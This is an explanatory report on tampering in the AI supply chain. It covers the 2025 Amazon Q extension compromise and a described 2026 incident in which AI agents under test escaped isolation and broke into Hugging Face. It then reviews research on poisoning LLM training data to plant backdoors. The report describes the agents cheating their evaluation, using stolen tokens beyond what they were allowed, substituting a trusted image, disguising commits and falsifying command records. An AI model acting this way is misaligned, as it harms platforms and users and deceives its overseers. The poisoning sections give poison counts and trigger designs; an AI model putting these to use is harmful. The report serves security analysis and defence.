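In July 2025 an attacker used a repository token to put malicious content into a released AI product, the Amazon Q extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. Amazon Q is a coding assistant from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, and the extension had nearly a million installs, according to TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked*.

AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that the extension's automated build system held a GitHub token with broader permissions than it needed. The attacker obtained the token and committed malicious code to the extension's public repository, and AWS then included the code in a release. AWS discovered the problem while investigating a flaw in its build service, which it described in a separate bulletin (AWS, 2025). Researchers had shown that an outsider could submit a pull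 request that extracted the repository's token from memory when the system built it, so the token probably did not leak through a careless upload.

Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* pieced together the following sequence from public records:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 July, 20:10 | The attacker commits a file containing a malicious prompt |
| 13 July, 20:30 | The attacker changes the packaging script so that release builds include the file |
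| 17 July, 20:29 | AWS releases version 1.84.0 with the malicious code |
| 18 July, 23:21 | Developers remove the change to the packaging script |
| 19 July, 03:58 | AWS releases version 1.85.0 without it |

The code was supposed to start Amazon Q's own agent, let it use every tool without asking the user, and give it the malicious prompt. TechRadar described the code as data-wiping. It never ran because the attacker had made a syntax error. AWS found no changes to customers' systems.

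The public history did little to prevent the attack. The malicious commits sat in an open repository for four days before the release, and the attacker had disguised one of them with a message copied from another developer's commit. The changed script also fetched the malicious file only in production builds, so ordinary tests would have missed it. Zenity Labs later reconstructed most of the attack from records that had been deleted from GitHub but kept in an independent archive of the site's activity. It could not establish how the attacker's change reached the main branch.

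The malicious version was the newest release for about 31.5 hours, which is *h* in this case. The million installs are a total, so they don't show how many people received version 1.84.0 in that time. AWS withdrew the version and told users to update, including anyone with a "forked or derivative" copy.

Researchers later demonstrated another weakness in how some AWS projects had set up their builds. AWS (2026) audited all of its open-source repositories in response and found no sign that anyone else had exploited the weakness.

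### Whether anyone has altered a popular model this way

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented case of someone using a leaked token to alter the weights of a popular model. In the Amazon Q case, the attacker changed a program and a prompt but not the underlying model. Lanyado, HiddenLayer and Unit 42 showed that attacks were possible, but they did not alter anyone else's published weights. Neither Wiz nor Microsoft reported that anyone had overwritten the models in the exposed storage account.

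The malicious models that researchers found on Hugging Face in 2026 were mostly new uploads by the attackers. In the November scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories, a researcher found only five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads between them. Faisal reports that they contained a Windows trojan and altered chat templates. Such a scan can't show whether a model's weights are the ones its publisher meant to release.

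After the July 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* cautions that such findings have limits. For instance, an intruder who made no unauthorised commit may still have had the access to make one.

The lack of known cases is some evidence that such attacks are rare. A change to a popular model would leave a commit that its owners could see, and the criminals behind the known thefts seem to want credentials and computing time. But investigators usually find malware because it does something noticeable, such as contacting an outside server, and a model that gives wrong answers to a few unusual questions looks much like any other model that makes mistakes. Publishers could look for tampering by comparing the weights now online with the files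 they uploaded, but nobody seems to have published a large check of that kind.

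## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion, in which exposed tokens were used

The intruders at Hugging Face were AI agents that OpenAI was testing. To measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, OpenAI gave them a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym and switched off some of the usual safeguards. The agents reached the internet from a test environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. Between 10 and 13 July 2026, they used leaked tokens and flaws in Hugging Face's software to break into the servers that run the live site.

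The agents were trying to cheat on the test. The test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on an improvised message board. OpenAI and Hugging Face both concluded that the agents wanted the solutions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, puts more weight on another motive, learning how the automatic scorer worked. Both aims required the agents to read files at Hugging Face, but neither gave them a reason to alter a published model.

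### Six tokens in May

OpenAI's agents had already used exposed Hugging Face tokens two months earlier. On 13 May an agent in a training run used one to search for a missing file. On 26 May other agents found six exposed tokens and used them to write to the site. OpenAI's log gives this order (times in UTC):

- At 20:04 an agent committed a file to a repository associated with a particular user's account.
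- At 20:15 an agent used the same token to request a new private dataset.
- At 20:49 agents set up a small application on the site to relay their web traffic.
- At 21:08 they set up another relay from a second account.

OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting these events to the July intrusion. According to its report, the agents used the tokens to create a repository, but the first commit came 11 minutes before the first confirmed request to create one. The agent may therefore have changed a repository that the token's owner already had, or the logs may lack an earlier request. OpenAI does not say what the repository contained or whether the owner knows about the commit.

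### Fourteen tokens in July

On 9 July an agent came across a dataset on Hugging Face that recorded another model's attempts at similar tasks. The dataset was gated, so the agent asked on the message board whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials. About a day later, another agent found 14 user tokens in a public Hugging Face dataset, confirmed that they had write access, and posted them on the board.

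METR counted only two working credentials. OpenAI's figure is probably better, because METR relied on AI tools for much of its reading and did not set out to check OpenAI's claims. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agent "reconstructed" the tokens before testing them. That may mean the dataset did not contain the complete tokens, which could explain why automatic scanning had not detected them.

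At first the agents used the tokens to pass as ordinary users and request access to gated datasets. A few requests succeeded. One agent picked a particular token because its owner's account looked well established, which made approval more likely.

Early on 11 July an agent published a malicious dataset. Hugging Face's servers open uploaded datasets so that visitors can preview the first rows. This dataset caused a server to return some of its own files, including credentials for Hugging Face's internal systems. That afternoon the agents began running their own commands on these servers, and eventually ran them on 41 of the dataset-processing workers.

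| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent finds 14 tokens with write access and shares them |
| 11 July, 04:35 | An agent uploads the malicious dataset |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server returns internal data |
| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent runs its first command on a Hugging Face server |
| 12 July, 16:18 | Agents take more credentials, including some for production databases |
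| 13 July, 00:50 | Agents download Hugging Face's private source code |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last action that Hugging Face could recover |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion, and announces this the next day |

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of their actions. Of these, 7,677 took place on 11 July, according to the daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

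The 14 user tokens mainly gave the agents a way to upload a file. A person could have registered an account to do this, but OpenAI has not observed any agent successfully registering one. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* attributes most of the later progress to exposed service credentials, which Hugging Face's own programs used.

Download counts therefore understate the danger of some tokens. If a platform has a flaw in how it processes uploads, a token for an obscure account can be as useful to an intruder as one for an account that hosts a famous model. OpenAI has not said whose accounts the 14 tokens belonged to.

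### What the agents altered

In its first disclosure, Hugging Face said that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and that it had verified its container images and published packages as clean. It was more definite in its later timeline, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes at length. There it said that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently related to the security tests, and that "No other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces, or packages were affected."

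The agents still wrote a lot to the site. They used one public dataset to pass commands to the compromised servers and collect the results. They also copied private data into public repositories. One agent took a private 16-megabyte archive of test material, encrypted it, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset.

OpenAI says that the agent "repurposed" an existing public repository for this, but neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face has said whether the repository belonged to the owner of a leaked token or the agents had created it themselves. If it belonged to a token's owner, the agents did change a user's public dataset, and Hugging Face's statement is true only in the narrower sense that nobody altered records other people rely on. The two companies' accounts don't conflict if the agents had created the repository.

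#### Hugging Face's source code

On 13 July an agent used a stolen credential to modify one of Hugging Face's private source-code repositories. It opened a draft pull request, which caused Hugging Face's automated build system to run the agent's code. The pull request was not merged and did not lead to a release or any change to the live site.

METR found that the agent had titled the request "Draft: CI diagnostics", as though it were a routine test of the build system. The attacker in the Amazon Q case also disguised a commit. Investigators who look only for suspicious descriptions would miss changes like these.

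#### A substituted image inside OpenAI

The agents tampered with a trusted container image inside OpenAI. OpenAI's test systems fetched container images by name from an internal store, which kept local copies. On 9 July an agent began trying to replace one of those copies, and it succeeded in storing its own image under the trusted name. Any system that then requested the image by that name could have received the substitute and run it.

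The agent was trying to get its assigned target to load this image, which would have made its task easy to complete. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that any other workload pulled or ran the image. METR describes agents trying to force a reload by shutting down their own targets, even though this would probably make them fail their tasks.

This attack has the same structure as replacing a popular model on its default branch, but it did not contribute to the Hugging Face intrusion.

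#### Another platform's image repository

Agents also used leaked credentials on a third platform, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. They found the credentials in a public archive of pasted text on 9 July and uploaded their first image 45 minutes later. One agent added a new tag, a readable name that points to a particular image, to an existing repository. OpenAI found no effect on the platform beyond the misuse of that one user's account. Adding a tag does not by itself change the images behind older tags, but the agent did use an exposed credential to modify someone else's repository.

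### The response

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. It revoked the credentials and tokens involved and began replacing others as a precaution. It also closed the code paths that let a dataset run commands, rebuilt the compromised machines and tightened the rules on what could run in its clusters (groups of servers managed together). It advised users to replace their tokens and review recent activity on their accounts.

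Hugging Face also changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week. The change was needed because the company's monitoring had connected the signs of the intrusion but failed to alert the team on call, according to Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*.

On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on the third platform. It contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials. OpenAI doesn't say how many there were, so it is unclear whether others still worked a week after the agents lost access. It also doesn't say whether anyone revoked the six tokens from May.

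Separate credentials for each cluster would have limited the damage. Around midnight at the end of 11 July, an agent used a single credential for Hugging Face's cluster-access tool to list about 54 internal destinations and gained administrator-level read access to a cluster. The extracts in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* show that Hugging Face counted "overly broad access, and long-lived credentials" among its weaknesses. Its priorities now include credentials that expire quickly and narrower trust between systems.

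### How far "no evidence of tampering" can reassure

The agents' motives are probably the best reason to believe that they did not alter the weights of popular models, since doing so would not have helped them pass the test. METR used AI tools to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the largest number joined. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in task solutions or records of earlier attempts. METR did not check these classifications in detail, but they fit what the agents did.

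This restraint might not have lasted if the agents had found something useful to change. According to METR, the agent that coordinated much of the cheating hoped that Hugging Face's servers also supplied the targets for the test, which would have let the agents replace those targets with easier versions they had already built. They found no such connection, but the image substitution inside OpenAI suggests that they would have used one.

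Investigators also had better records than in most break-ins. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from an outside server the agents had used as a base, and compared them with its own logs. OpenAI had the agents' written reasoning, and a human intruder would rarely leave a similar record.

Even so, the records are incomplete. The 17,600 actions are only those Hugging Face could recover, and it decoded most but not all of the agents' encrypted material. Its reconstruction starts on 9 July, so it doesn't cover the commits in May. METR found that agents had falsified records of commands in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. All the examples it noticed were small tests, though more careful falsification would have been harder to spot.

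A user's write token can change a model only through a visible commit, but the agents had broader access. They held credentials for production databases and used Hugging Face's signing material to forge a token for its internal storage. OpenAI reports that they used the forged token to read and download files. An intruder who could also write to the storage might replace a file without making a commit. The file would then no longer match its recorded hash, unless the intruder changed that record too. No published account reports that the agents tried to replace files this way, but an ordinary review of commits would not rule it out.

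Outside confirmation is limited. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its main findings, and Hugging Face worked with outside forensic specialists. METR's researchers published their own report, but their agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the security compromise from their review. Their work therefore supports the account of what the agents were trying to do more than it supports Hugging Face's statement about its files.

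The combined evidence makes tampering with a widely used model unlikely. The evidence against tampering is weaker for small repositories belonging to the owners of the leaked tokens, which the agents could access and had reason to use for storing files.

### What an outsider would need to check

An independent check would need four kinds of information:

1. **The affected accounts and dates.** The owners of the six tokens from May and the 14 from July could then review every commit made while the agents held them. Hugging Face could notify these owners privately without publishing their names.
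2. **Copies or hashes from before 26 May.** Many companies and researchers already have old copies of popular models to compare with the current files. Where the two differ, the publisher has to say whether it made the change.
3. **Storage and database logs.** These could show whether anyone replaced a file without making a commit. Only Hugging Face, or an auditor that it admits, can examine them.
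4. **The method behind "verified clean".** Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't say what it compared its packages and container images with. An outsider could rebuild them from source code that predates the intrusion and look for differences.

A research group could do the second check without Hugging Face's cooperation, perhaps starting with the 200 most downloaded models. It would have to download the current files and calculate their hashes itself, since an intruder with enough access could also have changed the hashes that the site displays.

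## Poisoning training data: how few altered records are enough

An attacker with write access to a dataset wants to alter as few records as will reliably change a model trained on it, because every change adds to the risk that someone notices. Until 2025, researchers usually expressed the number of records needed as a share of the dataset, which made attacks on large models look impractical. More recent experiments suggest that a few hundred altered records can install a simple backdoor in a model, across datasets of very different sizes. It is much less certain whether the backdoor still works after the rest of the model's training.

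### How a repeated pairing becomes a backdoor

A language model learns by predicting text. The training software compares the model's prediction for each text token in a passage with the actual token, then adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. It repeats this across the whole dataset, so any regular pattern in the data affects the weights.

A poisoner adds an artificial pattern to the training data, such as 300 documents in which nonsense always follows the same invented word. Training on each of these documents shifts the weights in the same direction, making nonsense more probable after that word. Training on the millions of clean documents changes the weights in other ways, but none of those documents contains the word, so they give the model no examples of anything else following it. This is probably why adding clean data does so little to dilute a backdoor.

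Developers train a chat model in several stages, and a poisoned record looks different in each.

| Stage | Normal training data | A poisoned record |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Billions or trillions of text tokens, mostly from the web | A document in which the attacker's text follows the trigger |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts, each with a good answer | A prompt containing the trigger, with the answer the attacker wants |
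| Preference training | Prompts, each with a better and a worse answer | A prompt containing the trigger, with the two answers swapped |

Preference training has two common forms. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on the pairs of answers. In the older method, developers first use the pairs to train a separate reward model that scores answers, then train the main model to produce answers that score well, often with an algorithm called PPO.

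The training stage an attacker targets affects how easily they can add poison and how long its effect has to last. Outsiders can add text to the web, and so perhaps to pretraining data, but a backdoor planted there has to survive every later stage. Fine-tuning and preference datasets are much smaller, and they are harder for outsiders to influence unless the developer downloads them from a public repository.

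### How outsiders could have poisoned web datasets

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could do this.

Many large image datasets contained only web addresses and captions, because the images took up too much space or raised copyright problems. Users had to download each image from its original site. Some of those sites' domain names had expired, so an attacker could buy them and supply different images. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. Researchers bought several such domains to monitor the traffic, without supplying any images, and counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned.

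Even 40,000 images would have been more than enough. In a private copy of LAION-400M, the researchers replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) and trained an image-recognition model on the result. The model misidentified a chosen image as they intended 60% of the time. In a similar test, they made a safety filter wrongly flag a chosen image as sexual or otherwise unsuitable more than 90% of the time. Each attack targeted a single image and did not create a trigger that would work on any input.

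Carlini and colleagues also studied Wikipedia, which publishes regular snapshots that developers use for training. For most articles, they could predict to within about 30 minutes when the snapshot process would reach the page. A malicious edit made just beforehand would stay in the snapshot even if an editor reversed it soon afterwards. They estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles this way, though Wikipedia's limits on editing would probably keep the real figure lower.

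The researchers looked for signs that someone had already used the expired-domain attack on two of the image datasets and found none. They proposed that publishers include a hash of each image so that downloaders could detect replacements. This defence works only if nobody has compromised the dataset's publisher, so it can't be relied on when a write token has been stolen. The thief can also change captions, labels and answers, whereas the buyer of an expired domain can change only the images.

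### From a fixed share to a fixed number

Earlier experiments on pretraining typically gave the attacker a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. If a dataset contains *N* text tokens and an attack needs a share *r* of them, the attacker has to supply

*p* = *r* × *N*

poisoned tokens. Developers train larger models on more text, so under this assumption *p* grows with the model, and the largest models are the hardest to poison.

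Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, which reported what was then the largest experiment of its kind. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each model on about 20 text tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found efficient. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

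They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poison documents at random through each dataset and trained every combination three times, for 72 models in total. Each poison document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish, and was meant to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever it encountered the trigger. The researchers chose this backdoor partly because they could measure its effect straight after pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests, for example, is hard to detect before the model has learned to refuse them.

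The researchers compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is a score that is low for predictable text and high for random text, and they counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poison documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size at the end of training, while output without the trigger remained coherent. With 100 documents the attack failed, so the minimum for this backdoor is between 100 and 250.

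The models also acquired the backdoor after training on similar numbers of poison documents. By that point, the 13-billion-parameter model had processed more than 20 times as much clean text as the 600-million-parameter one.

#### What this does to the poison rate

The poison documents averaged 1,680 text tokens, so 250 of them contained 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens. If that number stays roughly constant, the poison rate that an attacker needs falls as the dataset grows:

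*r* = 420,000 / *N*

The table compares this with the older assumption of a fixed 0.1% rate.

| Text tokens in the dataset | Share taken up by 250 documents | Poisoned tokens needed at a fixed 0.1% | Equivalent number of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 0.007% | 6 million | About 3,600 |
| 12 billion | 0.0035% | 12 million | About 7,100 |
| 260 billion | 0.00016% | 260 million | About 155,000 |

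The older assumption overestimates the attacker's work by a factor of about 620 for the largest dataset. Poisoning also tends to get easier as datasets grow, not harder as that assumption implies, because a larger dataset usually draws on more sources and so gives an attacker more places to insert the same 250 documents.

#### Why 250 isn't a universal number

Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They took partly trained versions of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and continued training them with poisoned text. Across poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, the attack success rate again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model was trained on.

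In one test, the researchers trained the model on batches that contained only poisoned samples, and the backdoor became reliable after about four batches of 1,024, or roughly 4,100 samples rather than 250. The amount of clean text used in training beforehand made no difference. Concentrating the poisoned samples was inefficient, possibly because learning the pairing takes a certain number of separate weight updates. The required number therefore seems nearly constant for a given backdoor and training method, but it can change a lot when either changes.

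#### The fine-tuning results

Fine-tuning gave a similar result with fewer records. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. When they varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The model still refused harmful requests that had no trigger or had a similar-looking phrase in its place.

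They repeated the test with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Installing the German backdoor with a success rate above 80% took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

The trainer's settings affected the number of poisoned examples needed more than the amount of clean data did. Raising the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the weights, cut that number from 90 to 20 in the 1,000-example dataset. An attacker who doesn't know the settings would need to add extra records to be confident the attack would work.

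The order of the examples also mattered. Poisoned examples worked best when spread evenly through the Llama training data. When they all came at the start, the clean examples that followed mostly removed the backdoor. Poisoned examples at the end worked if there were at least 100 of them and the learning rate stayed constant, but failed if the rate declined towards zero, as it does in many training runs.

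Souly and colleagues did not test whether the 250-document gibberish backdoor would survive the later stages that turn a pretrained model into a chatbot, but they did test whether further training would remove the German backdoor. After training on examples of German questions with English answers, the Pythia model almost never switched to German when the trigger appeared. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. But these examples opposed the backdoor's specific behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can't write examples to counter it. General safety training would help only if it happened to cover the same behaviour.

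### A pretraining backdoor that survived

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a backdoor through the whole process of building an AI agent. They trained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of web text. They then turned the models into agents that carry out tasks by writing computer commands, using clean data in three further stages: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check.

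In the main experiment, 0.1% of the pretraining text, or about 100 million tokens, was poisoned. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. The attacker could change that script at any time, and so could use the same backdoor first to steal files and later to delete them.

The researchers compared two ways of writing the poison. "Demonstrations" were imitation conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the malicious command. "Declarations" were ordinary-looking documents, such as technical notes, that stated as fact that the command belonged with the trigger. The researchers also compared two triggers. One was a string of rare characters that an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which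 could occur naturally on a target company's computers.

These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model after all the later training, averaged over three runs:

| Poison design | Trigger | Prompts with at least one success in 32 attempts | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | File path | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Declaration | Rare characters | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Demonstration | File path | 3.2% | 0.1% |
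| Demonstration | Rare characters | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the first measure because an agent may encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The rate per attempt is more useful for comparison with other studies. By either measure, the declarations worked far better than the demonstrations. The researchers suggest that a model learns a demonstration as a way of responding, which later training on clean conversations can overwrite, but learns a declaration more like a fact, which those conversations never correct.

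The success rate of the declaration backdoor with the file-path trigger over 32 attempts rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning. The earlier rate was probably lower because the model had not yet learned the conversation format used in the test. A developer who tested the model only after pretraining would have underestimated the danger.

#### How strong the 92.7% figure is

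The models trained without poison never produced the attacker's command, so the poison caused the behaviour. It is less clear that the file path alone triggers it. The test prompts asked for software to be set up, and the published example asks the agent to use a remote setup script. Downloading and running a script is a natural response to such a request. The poisoned models almost never produced the command on other tasks without the trigger, but the researchers don't report testing the same setup requests with a different company's name in the path. The models may have partly learned to use the attacker's script whenever someone asks for remote setup.

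The rare-character trigger has a better control. When the researchers replaced the trigger with a neutral identifier in the same tasks, the model produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. This backdoor is clearly specific to its trigger, but it is also much weaker.

The backdoor was stronger in larger models. With declarations and the file-path trigger, the success rate over 32 attempts was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. Individual runs varied widely, with the three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model ranging from 24.4% to 83.5%.

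#### What happened with less poison

The researchers also tried lower poison rates, mostly with one run each. For the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare-character trigger, the success rate over 32 attempts fell from 20.0% at a poison rate of 0.1% to 0.8% at 0.01%. At 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, it was 1.4%. The model produced nothing malicious on the same tasks without the trigger, so the backdoor apparently still had a slight effect, though the success rate per attempt was only 0.07%.

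With 250 documents, the success rate after later training was zero in all five configurations that Hu and colleagues tested. This doesn't contradict the result of Souly and colleagues, who used longer documents and tested a simpler behaviour before any later training. Judging by their stated rates, Hu and colleagues' poison documents averaged about 200 text tokens, so 250 of them contained about 50,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 in the earlier study. Their 2,500 documents, with about 500,000 tokens, are closer to that total.

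The low-rate results also cast some doubt on the idea that a fixed number of documents is enough for this kind of backdoor. With 50,000 documents and the rare-character trigger, the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 20.8%, but the 4-billion-parameter model, which trained on more clean text, reached only 0.8%. The difference could be due to chance, since each figure comes from a single run.

### A fine-tuning backdoor that preference training switched off

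In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor during fine-tuning and then applied preference training. They used Llama 3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3, another open-weight model. The backdoor made a model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

Their fine-tuning data contained 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples was enough for an attack success rate above 90%. That is 90 records, or 0.37% of the full dataset, which is consistent with the range Souly and colleagues found for fine-tuning.

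Clean preference training, with either DPO or PPO, then reduced the success rate to almost zero in every model. A developer who tested the finished model would probably have concluded that the backdoor was gone. Sanderson and colleagues argue that it was only inactive, because they could bring it back by poisoning the preference data as well.

The evidence for this is stronger for PPO than for DPO. With PPO, poisoning 5% of the preference pairs had almost no effect by itself, but in the larger models it revived a backdoor left over from fine-tuning, so some trace of that backdoor must have survived. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, resisted even the combined attack.

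With DPO, poisoned preference data could create a backdoor on its own. In the smallest model, poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs gave a success rate of 92.8%. Poisoning 1% of the pairs and 0.5% of the refusal examples used for fine-tuning, only about 23 examples, gave 100%. These percentages refer to two different datasets, so they don't represent a fixed number of records, although Sanderson and colleagues describe this as splitting a fixed budget of 1.5% between two stages.

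An inactive backdoor can't always be revived. When the researchers put a clean DPO stage between the poisoned fine-tuning and a poisoned PPO stage, the original backdoor mostly stayed suppressed. Each additional stage of clean training may make a backdoor harder to revive, at least when that training covers the same kind of behaviour.

### Why the results differ

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) poisoned training data to make models favour one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, in general rather than in response to a trigger. At a 0.1% poison rate, a 1.3-billion-parameter model's preference for the chosen company rose by 19.0 percentage points after pretraining, but only 2.6 points of that increase remained after clean fine-tuning.

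| Study | Stage and behaviour | Amount of poison | Effect before later training | Effect after clean later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining: gibberish | 250 documents | Strong at every model size | Not tested |
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining: switching to German | Varied | Close to 100% success | Near zero after training against the behaviour |
| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining: malicious command, with declarations and a file path | 0.1% of text tokens | 30.2% over 32 attempts | 92.7% over 32 attempts |
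| Sanderson and colleagues | Fine-tuning: answering harmful requests | 90 of 24,500 examples | Over 90% success | Near zero |
| Graf and colleagues | Pretraining: favouring a company | 0.1% of text tokens | Up 19.0 points | Up 2.6 points |

The most likely explanation is that the later training opposed the planted behaviour more directly in some studies than in others. Sanderson and colleagues planted a tendency to give harmful answers, then trained the model on thousands of comparisons that favoured harmless ones. Souly and colleagues countered a planted switch to German with examples of English answers. Hu and colleagues later trained their model on general skills, safe conversation and the use of commands, but apparently not on which script to run for a particular file path.

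Poison design also matters. Under the same later training, declarations succeeded but demonstrations almost completely failed. Hu and colleagues' main experiment also used about 240 times as many poisoned tokens as the 250-document attack, and the backdoor almost disappeared when they used much less poison.

These studies don't show whether backdoors planted during pretraining last longer than those planted during fine-tuning, because the studies also differ in behaviour, design, amount of poison and model. A fair test would plant the same backdoor at each stage and then apply the same later training, which none of them did.

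The effect of model size is also unsettled. Hu and colleagues found that larger models retained more of the backdoor, while Graf and colleagues found that larger models lost more of the bias. Both trends could be real, since Graf and colleagues used mostly smaller models, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and studied a mild preference rather than a triggered command.

### What carries over to a hosted dataset

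Someone who edits a hosted dataset can be much surer of reaching the training data than someone who posts text on the web. Graf and colleagues estimated the chances for a poisoner who leaves comments on web pages:

- About 3.4% of the pages they sampled had a comment section.
- The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments.
- About 5.5% of the resulting documents survived the filters that dataset builders use to remove unsuitable text.

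Multiplying these gives 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. To get 250 poisoned documents into a training set, the attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, of which only a little over 6,000 would have a comment section. The estimate comes from simulations with one set of filters, so another developer's number could be quite different.

An attacker with a write token skips the first two steps, because the altered records are already in the dataset. If the developer uses the dataset as it is, they skip the filters too, and 250 altered records produce 250 poisoned records in training. Otherwise, let *k* be the number of poisoned records that the backdoor needs, *s* the share that survives the developer's filters, and *m* the share of the dataset that the developer uses. The attacker then has to alter about

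*k* / (*s* × *m*)

records. Suppose the developer's filters are as strict as those that Graf and colleagues tested, and the developer uses a random tenth of what remains. The attacker would need 250 / (0.055 × 0.1), or about 45,000 records. That is still only 0.045% of a dataset with 100 million documents. It is also probably too high, since text in a published dataset has usually passed similar filters already.

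#### Filtering, deduplication and rewriting

Ordinary filters remove many poisoned documents, but mostly by accident, because they screen for the general quality of the page and don't detect the poison itself. In Graf and colleagues' test, 7.2% of pages with genuine comments passed, compared with 5.5% of pages with planted ones. Removing duplicates made no difference in that test. It would stop an attacker who pasted in the same document 250 times, but Hu and colleagues used a language model to write documents on thousands of topics in dozens of styles.

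Some developers also have a language model rewrite their training text. According to Graf and colleagues, this removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two thirds of the claims meant to change a model's beliefs. Souly and colleagues showed that 250 documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish, so the best evidence that a small number of records is enough comes from a kind of poison that careful developers are likely to remove. Poison in plain prose is harder to remove, but in the agent experiments it needed far more documents to have a strong effect.

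#### Control over placement

The attacker can choose which records to change, but usually not when the model will see them, because most developers shuffle their data before training. Shuffling probably helps the attacker, since Souly and colleagues found that poisoned records worked best when spread evenly. Choosing the records is more useful for targeting a particular field or subset, such as the answers in a fine-tuning dataset or its refusal examples.

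An attacker whose token covers a whole organisation might be able to change both a fine-tuning dataset and a preference dataset. Sanderson and colleagues' results suggest that changing both could be much more effective than changing either alone. But the developer would have to use both datasets, and large companies often prepare this data privately.

#### Who is most exposed

The most exposed developers are probably small teams that fine-tune an open-weight model on a public dataset and release it without further training. Fifty to a hundred altered examples could be enough to plant a backdoor, and there may be no later preference training to suppress it. In 2023, Lanyado's team could have changed any of 14 popular datasets, and one altered revision might have reached many such developers.

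A large company training a model from scratch is a harder target. It mixes data from many sources, filters it again, may have downloaded its copy of the altered dataset long before the attack, and puts the model through several later training stages. The attacker also can't see which of these steps the company takes, or test the result until the model is public.

### What remains untested at frontier scale

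The largest of these pretraining experiments trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens. If 250 documents were also enough to poison a dataset 38 times larger, with 10 trillion tokens, the poison would make up about one token in 24 million. Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean data by a factor of about 43, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, so this extrapolation is almost as wide as the range they tested. It is plausible because the number of poisoned documents needed showed no sign of rising within that range, but nobody has published a direct test.

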